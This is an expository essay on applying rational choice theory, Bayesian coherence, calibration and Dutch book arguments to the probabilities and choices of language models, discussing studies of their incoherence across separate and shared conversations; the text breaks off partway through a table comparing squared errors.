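# Behavioural economics and rational decision theory as tools for evaluating language-model judgments

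## Rational choice theory, behavioural economics and the outputs of language models

Rational choice theory, which philosophers usually call decision theory, sets out how an agent's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together. Behavioural economics began with experiments on how far people depart from that ideal. Researchers now apply both to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model for probabilities or offer it choices, and compare the answers with what the theory requires. Their interest is partly practical. As the economist Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), people increasingly use these models for forecasts, rankings and recommendations.

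The theory's standard of rationality is weaker than the everyday word "rational" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls it a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the circumstances. An agent can have odd desires and beliefs and still count as rational, as long as they are coherent.

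### The rational agent and the umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory of choice with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. With a little more detail, the same example can also illustrate the theory of belief.

The walker is neither sure of rain nor sure of a dry day. Her degree of belief in rain, as a number between 0 and 1, is her *credence*; let it be 0.6. Her credence in a dry day must then be 0.4, because credences in possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out have to sum to 1. None may be negative, and the credence in a broader statement has to equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. (One argument for obeying them is that a clever bookmaker could otherwise sell the walker a set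 of bets, a "Dutch book", on which she loses money whatever the weather does.)

Now she looks out of the window. Before looking, she had credences about the morning sky as well as the afternoon's rain:

| | Clear morning | Cloudy morning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain later | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| No rain later | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The sky is clear. *Bayesian Epistemology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard rule for revising credences: to reduce every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Setting the cloudy column to zero leaves 0.12 for rain and 0.24 for no rain, and dividing both by their total of 0.36 gives one third and two thirds. She already thought a clear morning followed by a dry day twice as likely as a clear morning followed by rain, and the evidence gave her no reason to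 change that ratio.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Her credence in rain before looking, the *prior*, was 0.6. The *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, was 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. Her new credence, the *posterior*, is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of a clear morning: 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 1/3.

To choose, she also needs to assign values, or *utilities*, to the outcomes, such as 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry with free hands. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, she should pick the act with the highest expected utility. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Before she looks outside, leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. After she sees the clear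 sky, leaving it yields about 6.7, so she should leave it. The two acts have equal expected utility when her credence in rain is one half.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the same outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, she would rank them as before, but at a credence of 0.6 leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Decision theorists use gambles to give the sizes a meaning. A utility of 5, halfway between 0 and 10, means that the walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a coin toss between getting wet and walking free. A utility in this sense describes her preferences, including those among risks, and need not be an amount of pleasure or money.

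The discussion above does not establish whether 0.6 was a reasonable starting credence, or prior. Philosophers disagree about how far rationality constrains priors. On the most permissive view, subjective Bayesianism, any coherent prior is allowed, so a walker could start the day 99% sure of rain in the Sahara without violating any rule of rationality.

### Testing people against the standard

Economists once used rational choice theory both to set out how people should choose and to predict how they would. Everybody knew that people miscalculate, but Richard Thaler recalled in his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, that this worried no one because random errors cancel out on average. He was impressed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that the errors are predictable. For instance, people guess that gun homicides in the United States outnumber gun suicides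 because homicides get more publicity and so come to mind more easily, but suicides are about twice as common. Errors like this don't cancel out, because most people make them in the same direction.

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky proposed *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose among risky options. According to the theory, people respond to gains and losses relative to a reference point rather than to their total wealth, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Thaler concluded that economics needs both a *normative* theory, which defines rational choice, and a *descriptive* theory, which predicts what people will do. He urges his business students to maximise expected utility, but he thinks prospect theory is a much better guide to how people choose.

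Evidence that people break the expected-utility rule therefore counts against it as a description of how they choose, but leaves open whether they ought to follow it, which theorists still dispute. Some defend a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which the orthodox theory forbids. *Human Rationality in Research*, by the psychologist Hahn (2026), describes others who hold that the usual norms demand too much of people with limited time and memory, and that a crude rule of thumb may work well in the environment where people use it.

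Researchers can compare a language model's answers with the normative standard or with the answers people give. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put sixteen questions from the psychology of bias to twelve models and classified each response as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people choose) or neither. The last category matters because a theory built to describe human error may not apply to a model's errors.

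### Fit among answers and fit with the world

Coherence is an *internal* criterion because it concerns whether an agent's answers fit one another. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 has made an error whatever the weather turns out to be, because the probabilities sum to more than 1. An *external* criterion compares the answers with the facts. Answers can meet the internal criterion and fail the external one. For example, someone who gives snow in Cairo tomorrow a probability of 0.99 and no snow 0.01 is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

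Conversely, as Andrews notes, a model can match the observed frequencies on many events and still be incoherent. For example, its probabilities for rain might agree well with the record but not sum to one with the probabilities it gives for dry days when asked separately. In research on people, the choice of criterion has influenced the conclusions. Psychologists who checked answers against logic and probability theory mostly reported failure, while those who checked predictions against outcomes were often more impressed.

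Internal tests have a large practical advantage because they need no answer key. A researcher can invent events with known logical relations and check the model's probabilities against those relations alone. External tests need outcomes, and for forecasts that may mean waiting months.

The most common external criterion is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group forecasts by stated probability, find the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

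The *Brier score* works forecast by forecast. Code an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Suppose that it rains on three days out of ten, and that three people made forecasts for each day:

| | Forecasts of rain | Calibration error | Brier score |
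|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 every day | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.6 on five days, three of them wet; 0 on five dry days | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cal | 1 on the same five days as Ben; 0 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Ben's three wet days add (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 each to his score and his two false alarms add 0.36 each, which makes 1.2 over ten days, or 0.12 on average. Ann is as well calibrated as Ben, but her forecast is far less useful because it is the same every day. Cal is overconfident, since it rained on only 60% of the days when he was certain it would, yet he scores slightly better than Ann. The Brier score rewards both calibration and distinguishing wet days from dry ones, so good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster is good.

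Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system, which his score achieves. If a forecaster's honest credence in rain is 0.6 and she reports *q*, her expected score is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*². This is lowest, at 0.24, when *q* is 0.6; claiming to be certain of rain would raise it to 0.4. A measure with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Brier summed the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those now used for yes-or-no questions. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. His forecasters were not well calibrated. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only about half of the occasions to which they had given a probability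 of 80% or more.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the benchmark for no skill. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on questions about real events, compared with 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. AI models have likely closed that gap since then, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

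A forecaster can get a low Brier score, which normally indicates accuracy, without knowing anything about the individual events. If only one event in twenty comes true, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores below 0.05. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, reports base-rate comparisons alongside their Brier scores.

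### What a language model gives the tester

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from that distribution. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At zero the output is in principle the same every time, and higher values spread the draws more evenly over the tokens. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in their main tests.

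A researcher who wants a model's probability of rain therefore has several places to look, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four of them:

- the probability the model assigns to the token "yes" at the point where its answer would begin;
- the share of "yes" answers when the researcher puts the same question many times, ten in that study;
- a percentage that the model writes out on request;
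- a verbal hedge such as "probably", which somebody then has to translate into a number.

These need not agree, and even one of them may have no single value, since the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that changing this text alone could reverse whether the token probabilities or the written ones looked better calibrated. The *elicitation*, the whole procedure a researcher uses to get a number or a choice out of a model, is thus part of any result. It includes the wording, whether questions share a conversation, and whether the model runs in a *reasoning mode*, writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

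Choices are the other kind of output. A prompt may ask the model to choose between $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000, or to divide a budget among goods at stated prices. A single choice seldom breaks any rule, because some set of preferences will usually explain it, so the tests look for conflicts across many choices. Hahn treats whether a model that picks the $500 has decided anything, or believes what it writes about the rain, as a largely conceptual question, and how well the outputs fit the norms as an entirely empirical one.

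### Cheap trials without stakes

People are difficult subjects for tests of the axioms of rational choice. They get tired, and they remember their earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. A thorough test also needs far more questions than a person will answer, though a model can answer them all. Andrews suggests that the huge number of possible comparisons, a nuisance with human subjects, may become an advantage with models, because researchers can generate problems and collect responses in large numbers at little cost, and can word the same problem in several ways to see whether the answer changes.

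Researchers can also ask each question in a fresh conversation. This lets them control which earlier questions and answers the model receives, whereas they cannot control what a human participant remembers. Bini and colleagues collected 100 responses to each question from each model and treated every call as a separate participant. Where the original experiment needed one person to answer two linked questions, they put both in a single call. For a task with successive rounds of forecasts, they gave the model the full history each round.

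A hundred calls treated as "participants" are a hundred draws from one model at one setting, not a sample of a hundred different minds. They show how much that model's answers vary, and at a temperature of zero the answers would all be much the same. Making more calls does not make the result hold for other models.

Experimenters who test language models give up real stakes. Economists like to pay subjects according to their choices, on the theory that people take more care when a bad answer costs them money. A model that reads "you have been given 1,000" has no money at stake. Much of the classic human evidence also came from hypothetical questions, so the contrast with people is less sharp than it looks, but a person asked about losing $1,000 has at least handled money and regretted losing it. The closest a model comes to having a stake is in training, when developers can shape its later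 answers by using a measure such as the Brier score as the reward.

The missing stakes also change the force of the Dutch book argument. A human bettor has reason to make her credences coherent because she could otherwise face a sure loss. A model has no money of its own to lose, so if it places bets or makes purchases for someone, that person bears the loss from its incoherence.

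## Whose judgment is tested: token probabilities, stated numbers and roles

If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and another puts the chance of a dry day at 0.5, they disagree, but neither is incoherent. The two probabilities add up to 1.2, which is an error only if both come from the same judge. It is easy to tell whether two numbers came from the same person, but less clear what counts as the judge in a language model. It could be the network, which has next-token probabilities for every question. It could be whatever produces the numbers the model writes out. It could also be something smaller, such as a single conversation or a role that the prompt assigns. The same two answers may be incoherent under one of these definitions and coherent under another.

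### A credence from the probability of "yes"

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) treat the network as the one making the judgments and ask whether rules of coherence apply to it at all. The question is whether a language model is more like a toaster, which breaks no rules of rationality because none apply to it, or a person with contradictory beliefs, who is subject to the rules and breaks them.

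Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pre-training, the first stage of training, generally has no beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Pre-training rewards the network only for predicting text, so an internal state that misrepresents the world isn't defective if it predicts the text well. The model also doesn't have to be coherent, since the text it has to predict is full of contradictions.

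Later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the network's internal states acquire truth as part of their purpose, and coherence follows from that purpose. The argument draws on the philosopher James Joyce's theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain give squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whether or not it rains. Changing both credences to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case.

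The weak point is the link between reward and truth. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and there would be less reason to think that a model trained mostly for those qualities aims at truth.

To measure a network's credence in a statement *p*, they look at the text that could follow the question "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and of all the ways of disagreeing, and ignore everything else:

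credence in *p* = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.54, disagrees with probability 0.06, and gives an evasive reply with probability 0.40. Its credence is then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. In practice, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone may give a good enough approximation.

This definition works for any statement and doesn't require the model to talk about probability. It can also be used to test coherence, because the credences in *p* and not-*p* come from two different questions and the formula doesn't force them to sum to 1. But the definition captures only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. And when the two credences don't sum to 1, the cause may be a lapse of rationality or accurate learning from incoherent text. To tell these apart, researchers would have to control how incoherent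 the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report early results from such an experiment, in which the network's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training text.

### Beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) examines *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way from the prompt to the token probabilities. Researchers read these with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a well-known example. A network learned the board game Othello from only lists of moves, and a probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

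A probe that separates true sentences from false ones has not necessarily found beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a representation that deserves the name:

- accuracy: it matches the truth on subjects where the model can be expected to know it;
- coherence: it respects the logical relations between statements;
- uniformity: it marks truth in the same way across different subjects;
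- use: the model's output depends on it.

Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy. A probe that only detected the word "not" could give every plain sentence a 1 and its negation a 0, and each pair would sum to 1. Accuracy is not enough either, because a probe may pick up something that correlates with truth in its training sentences and then fail on a new subject. Uniformity guards against that, though Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a matter of degree and expect real models to have it only in part.

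By these standards, a model that passes a coherence test meets one of the four conditions for belief. The machine-learning researcher Wilder takes a more practical view in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, arguing that talk of beliefs is productive if a system's behaviour is coherent enough to predict what it will do. On either view, researchers can run the test without settling whether the model believes anything, but they must decide which answers belong together.

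### Goldstein's impossibility argument

The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, is concerned with the probabilities and choices that a model writes out. He argues that these cannot be fully coherent, however large the network, and he relies on four premises:

1. A language model produces text by way of its next-token probabilities. It either takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy* decoding, or draws one at random.
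2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities respect meaning. For instance, "yes" is as probable after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?" Goldstein calls this *semantic coherence*.
3. When a question concerns a likelihood or a preference, the probabilities remain spread over several answers.
4. Each question comes in a separate conversation, so the model has no access to its earlier answers.

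He illustrates the conclusion with two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. The token probabilities behave as if the network were weighing three hypotheses about their chances:

| | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis P | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis Q | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis R | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
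| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A greedy model answers 30% for A and 40% for B, following P. For "A or B", however, Q and R agree on 30%, which gives that answer a probability of 0.6, so the model answers 30% rather than 70%. This puts the chance of "A or B" below the chance of B alone. If the model trades at these prices, it pays $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for a $100 bet on B, sells a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens.

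A person with the same doubts would report the weighted averages, which are coherent because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. The model's answers are incoherent because it picks the most likely answer to each question separately.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. A model might give a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. The rankings that put A above B then have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A greedy model therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap around the circle. The same pattern occurs in voting, where a majority can have circular preferences even though no single voter does.

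### Testing the premises

Deterministic decoding doesn't remove the incoherence, because the answers in the table already come from greedy decoding. Random sampling makes it worse, since the model may then give different answers to the same question. But determinism doesn't cause the incoherence, because a greedy model would be coherent if its most probable answers were 21%, 25% and 46%.

Real models violate semantic coherence to some extent. Goldstein's example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that had learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. The problem shrank in larger models. He also considers a model that violates semantic coherence by design, answering some questions freely and making its other answers agree with those. He argues that training would push against this, because people who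 accept A also tend to accept "A or B", so such a model would predict text less well. The proof does not apply to a model without semantic coherence, but the model's answers may still be incoherent for other reasons.

The premise about spread is the most doubtful. Goldstein defends it on the grounds that people write varied things about likelihoods and that training penalises extreme predictions. This is plausible for a network that has only learned to predict text. But a network can put almost all its probability on one token when a prompt has only one right answer, as with "17 × 3 =", and developers could train it to treat a request for a probability in the same way. It would then do the averaging internally and put nearly all its probability on 21%. Goldstein thinks the way models are trained rules this out, but training methods can change. His argument supports the claim that incoherence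 is likely under certain conditions, but not the "never" in his title.

Stated numbers are important to this solution. Suppose that A and B each have a probability of 0.4 and the model may answer only yes or no. A greedy model denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", and averaging would not help. Goldstein acknowledges that some philosophers regard such answers as reasonable best guesses. A tester who wants credences should therefore not infer them from single yes-or-no answers.

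Reasoning before answering affects the calculation more than the argument. The model can do the averaging in its written steps, after which one number is by far the most probable. With random sampling, however, those steps may differ between conversations, and even careful calculations can give inconsistent numbers if they start from different assumptions.

Goldstein drops the conclusion when all the questions are asked in one conversation. If the text already contains "30%" for A and "40%" for B, a sufficiently capable model has only one sensible continuation for "A or B". He suggests that each conversation may then be a separate agent that disappears when the conversation ends.

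### Separate and shared conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate and shared conversations directly. They took forecasting questions about politics, business and other news from the benchmark ForecastBench and built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 1.
- A more demanding version of an event can't be more probable than a less demanding one. Each of these scenarios had six thresholds, such as the share of Donbass under Russian control.
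- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

A model that breaks any of these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both in a reasoning mode, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no such mode. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and a candidate who is not a Democrat 55%. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

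Violations became much rarer for all three models when the related questions appeared in the same conversation. The rate fell to three scenarios in 30 (10%) for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

The high rates of incoherence in separate conversations should be discounted somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a failure, however small, so totals of 1.05 and 1.23 counted equally. They also used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model may give different numbers when asked the same question twice. Repeating identical questions would show how much of the incoherence is due to this noise.

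A few scenarios also assume logical relations that don't always hold. One treats Elon Musk's removal as head of Tesla before 2027 as the opposite of his still holding the job at the start of 2027, but he could also resign. Another treats courts "blocking" a restriction on postal ballots as the same event as courts "striking it down". A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down may be sensible. Gemini and Gemma gave striking down the higher probability, which is harder to defend.

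None of this explains the large drop in a shared conversation, because the questions and the temperature were the same. The reasoning models clearly could apply the rules of probability when the conversation included their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues infer that separate conversations have no common representation of the model's beliefs to draw on. So for the numbers these models write, it makes much more sense to treat the conversation as a single judge than to treat the network as one.

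Within a conversation, a model can keep its answers coherent by calculating later ones from earlier ones. A model that has just written 50% for a Democrat can answer the opposite question by subtraction. If the opposite question had come first and the model had answered 55%, subtraction would have given the Democrat 45%. Both conversations would be coherent, but their probabilities would differ. Coherence within a conversation is compatible with an almost arbitrary starting point. It also gives little protection to someone who asks about related events on different days and bets on all the answers, because those bets depend on the network's consistency across conversations.

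One remedy is to carry a written record of beliefs from each conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues recommend this for AI systems that do scientific research, partly because people could inspect the record, but they leave building it to future work. By Goldstein's reasoning, it should help because it gives every new conversation access to the old answers. An evaluation would then test the judgment of the model together with its record. The first questions would have an outsized influence on later answers unless the system could revise its recorded beliefs. A long record could also contain contradictions that are difficult to find, because checking a large body of text for logical consistency is computationally hard, as Hofweber and colleagues note.

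### A choice that stays unwritten

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of Twenty Questions to test whether a conversation can be treated as a judge with its own beliefs and intentions that last until it ends. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten other items and was told to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that this question never appeared in the main game.

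The table gives the average share of turns on which the named item changed, with the results for reasoning modes in brackets.

| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% (29%) | 11% (11%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% (54%) | 38% (27%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% (71%) | 12% (33%) |

The item changed at least once in nearly every game. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero in the standard modes, so random sampling did not cause the changes there. They could not do this for every reasoning mode, and reasoning had no consistent effect. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

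GPT-4o's answers are the most telling. The researchers used another model to look for contradictions and found none in its games, although the item it named changed in every one. At each point its answers fitted some item on the list, but not always the same one. GPT-4o may never have chosen an item, and may have named whichever one best fitted the conversation so far each time it was asked. The researchers' term, "drift", suggests instead that it chose an item and then lost track of it. When they wrote the chosen item into the conversation, the drift went away.

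They also found that training could improve one kind of consistency without the other. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values. This cut the rate of change from 37% to 14%, but the model's answers still contradicted one another in every game. When they instead trained it on the text of its replies about the secret number, contradictions fell to 14% of games, but the rate of change was still 32%.

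The game shows that a transcript without contradictions is poor evidence of a settled state behind it. It doesn't show that a model's credences about the world are as unstable as its choice of an arbitrary secret. A network has learned much about elections and wars that remains in place between conversations, whereas nothing in its training favours one number on a list over another. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, use a similar idea in a multiple-choice test where every option is correct, so that a model's skill at the task doesn't distort the measure of its consistency.

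### Fixing a role

Andrews proposes another way to define the judge. The tester assigns the model a role, such as a forecaster who assesses weather probabilities, and keeps it the same for a whole batch of questions. The answers within the batch must then be consistent with each other. He doesn't require answers from different roles to agree, because it is unclear that they should. For example, it isn't an error if a model gives a recession one probability as an optimistic investor in one prompt and another as a cautious regulator in a different prompt.

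He makes no such allowance for wording. If rewording a problem or reordering its words changes the answer within a role, he counts that as a violation. The distinction is sensible because a change of role may be a request for a different point of view, whereas a paraphrase is not.

The experiment by Filbry and colleagues suggests that giving a model a role is not enough to make its judgments coherent. Every prompt, in both separate and shared conversations, told the model that it was "an expert predictor of future events", but most of the related answers still conflicted unless the conversation included the model's earlier answers. A role may even reduce consistency. Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" made models' choices under a budget substantially less consistent.

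Testing one role at a time also misses conflicts between roles. A bank might use the same model as a loan officer and as a risk analyst. The model could be coherent in each role but give incompatible probabilities for the same default, and the bank would bear the loss if it acted on both. Many users assign no role, but their wording may imply one without their noticing. For example, a worried patient and a doctor can ask about the same symptom in very different terms. A tester could put the same questions under several roles and report the disagreement between roles separately from incoherence within each one. Some of that disagreement would be legitimate, but an honest adviser has little reason to give different numbers in different roles when the question is factual, such as how often a drug causes a given side effect.

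## Coherent probabilities and how incoherence is measured

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a statement A and 0.5 to not-A, with the same role and settings for both questions. The two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. It is harder to explain why the error matters when the model loses nothing by it, and to say how bad it is compared with other incoherent answers.

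### The laws of probability as checks

The laws of probability follow from three axioms: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. For example, the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1 because the two statements exclude each other and "A or not-A" is a logical truth.

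Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the laws into ten checks on a model's forecasts. These six cover the main relations:

| Check | Requirement | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.6 for A, 0.5 for not-A |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.6 for snow tomorrow, 0.5 for snow this week |
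| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more probable than either, and no less probable than their sum minus 1 | 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.4 for both (the minimum is 0.5) |
| Conditional probability | "A and B" equals A times B given A | 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B given A, 0.4 for both (it should be 0.3) |
| Total probability | A equals the average of A given B and A given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B | 0.9 for rain if cloudy, 0.2 if clear, 0.5 for cloud, 0.7 for rain (it should be 0.55) |

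The other four set limits on "A or B", relate "or" to "and" in two ways, and extend the conditional rule to three events.

A forecaster can pass some of the checks without any knowledge or skill. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies negation, paraphrase and total probability. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because the probability of "A and B" should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, which is 0.25 here, but the forecaster answers 0.5. A report that a model "passes consistency checks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which ones.

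### The sure loss

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a single condition that covers all the laws of probability. If someone's credence in A is 0.6, a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise is 60 cents, and she should be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. De Finetti's theorem states that, for any finite list of statements, no set of bets at the prices set by her credences guarantees her a loss if and only if some probability function gives every statement on the list the same credence she does.

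In the example, a bookmaker sells the model a $1 bet on A for 60 cents and a $1 bet on not-A for 50 cents. The model pays $1.10 and gets back $1, because exactly one of the bets must win. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought both bets instead of selling them.

The other half of the theorem, which concerns whether a probability function fits the credences, can be put geometrically. We can write each way the statements could turn out as a row of ones and zeros. A set of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these rows. For A and not-A, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages lie on the line of points (*x*, 1 − *x*). The credences (0.6, 0.5) are incoherent because they are not on that line.

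The theorem is mathematics and does not by itself show that incoherence is irrational. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the premises that the argument needs:

1. An agent's credences match her betting prices.
2. If betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.
3. If there is such a set, the agent is open to losing money whatever happens.
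4. It is irrational to be open to such a loss.

He adds the premise, often omitted from presentations of the argument, that an agent who obeys the laws of probability is safe from a guaranteed loss. Without it, the argument would give no reason to obey them. His example is death, which is no reason to obey the laws because everyone dies whether or not they obey them.

Nobody disputes premise 2 or its converse, but the other three are open to objection. Premise 1 fails when a bet has value beyond its expected payout. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may pay more for a chance of getting one than her credence would justify. Conditional probabilities raise a further problem. De Finetti priced the probability of B given A using a bet on B that is called off, with the price refunded, if A turns out false. Hájek gives a case where the price of such a bet is a poor guide to credence. You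 may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would be unlikely ever to know. But you should highly value a bet that you will know, called off if the CIA isn't spying, because by the time you learn that the bet is on, you know about the spying.

Premise 3 assumes that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for his bus fare. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse both together, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Measuring the prizes in utility instead of dollars would avoid this problem. But decision theorists usually define utility by proving that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if she had a utility function and coherent probabilities. As Hájek observes, that proof is already an argument for coherence, so the Dutch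 book may add nothing.

Premise 4 is the hardest to apply to a language model, which has no money of its own to lose and may never bet. A person can also refuse to bet. Incoherence also does not always lead to a loss. A bookmaker could buy both bets from the model at the model's own prices, in which case the model would receive $1.10 and pay out only $1. Philosophers call this a "Czech book".

Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher who introduced the argument in 1926, interpreted it in a way that doesn't depend on anyone losing money. Selling a $1 bet on not-A for 50 cents has the same result as buying a $1 bet on A for 50 cents: a gain of 50 cents if A is true and a loss of 50 cents if it is false. The model in the example therefore values the same bet at 60 cents under one description and 50 cents under another. The bookmaker only exposes this conflict. This interpretation is the most useful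 one for language models because their answers often change with the wording, but it still treats incoherence as a fault in how an agent values bets. The philosopher David Christensen doubted that someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has a problem with her preferences. His doubt seems right, since the fault appears to lie in the beliefs themselves.

### Lower error whichever way A turns out

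The accuracy argument uses distance from the truth instead of lost money. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti distinguished two senses of coherence, one based on bets and the other on the Brier score. Forecasts are coherent in the second sense if no rival set of forecasts would get a better score in every possible case. In 1998, James Joyce turned this idea into an argument about rational belief, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on his theorem.

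The table compares the model's answers with two coherent alternatives, adding the squared errors for A and not-A:

| Credences in A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.320 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.720 |

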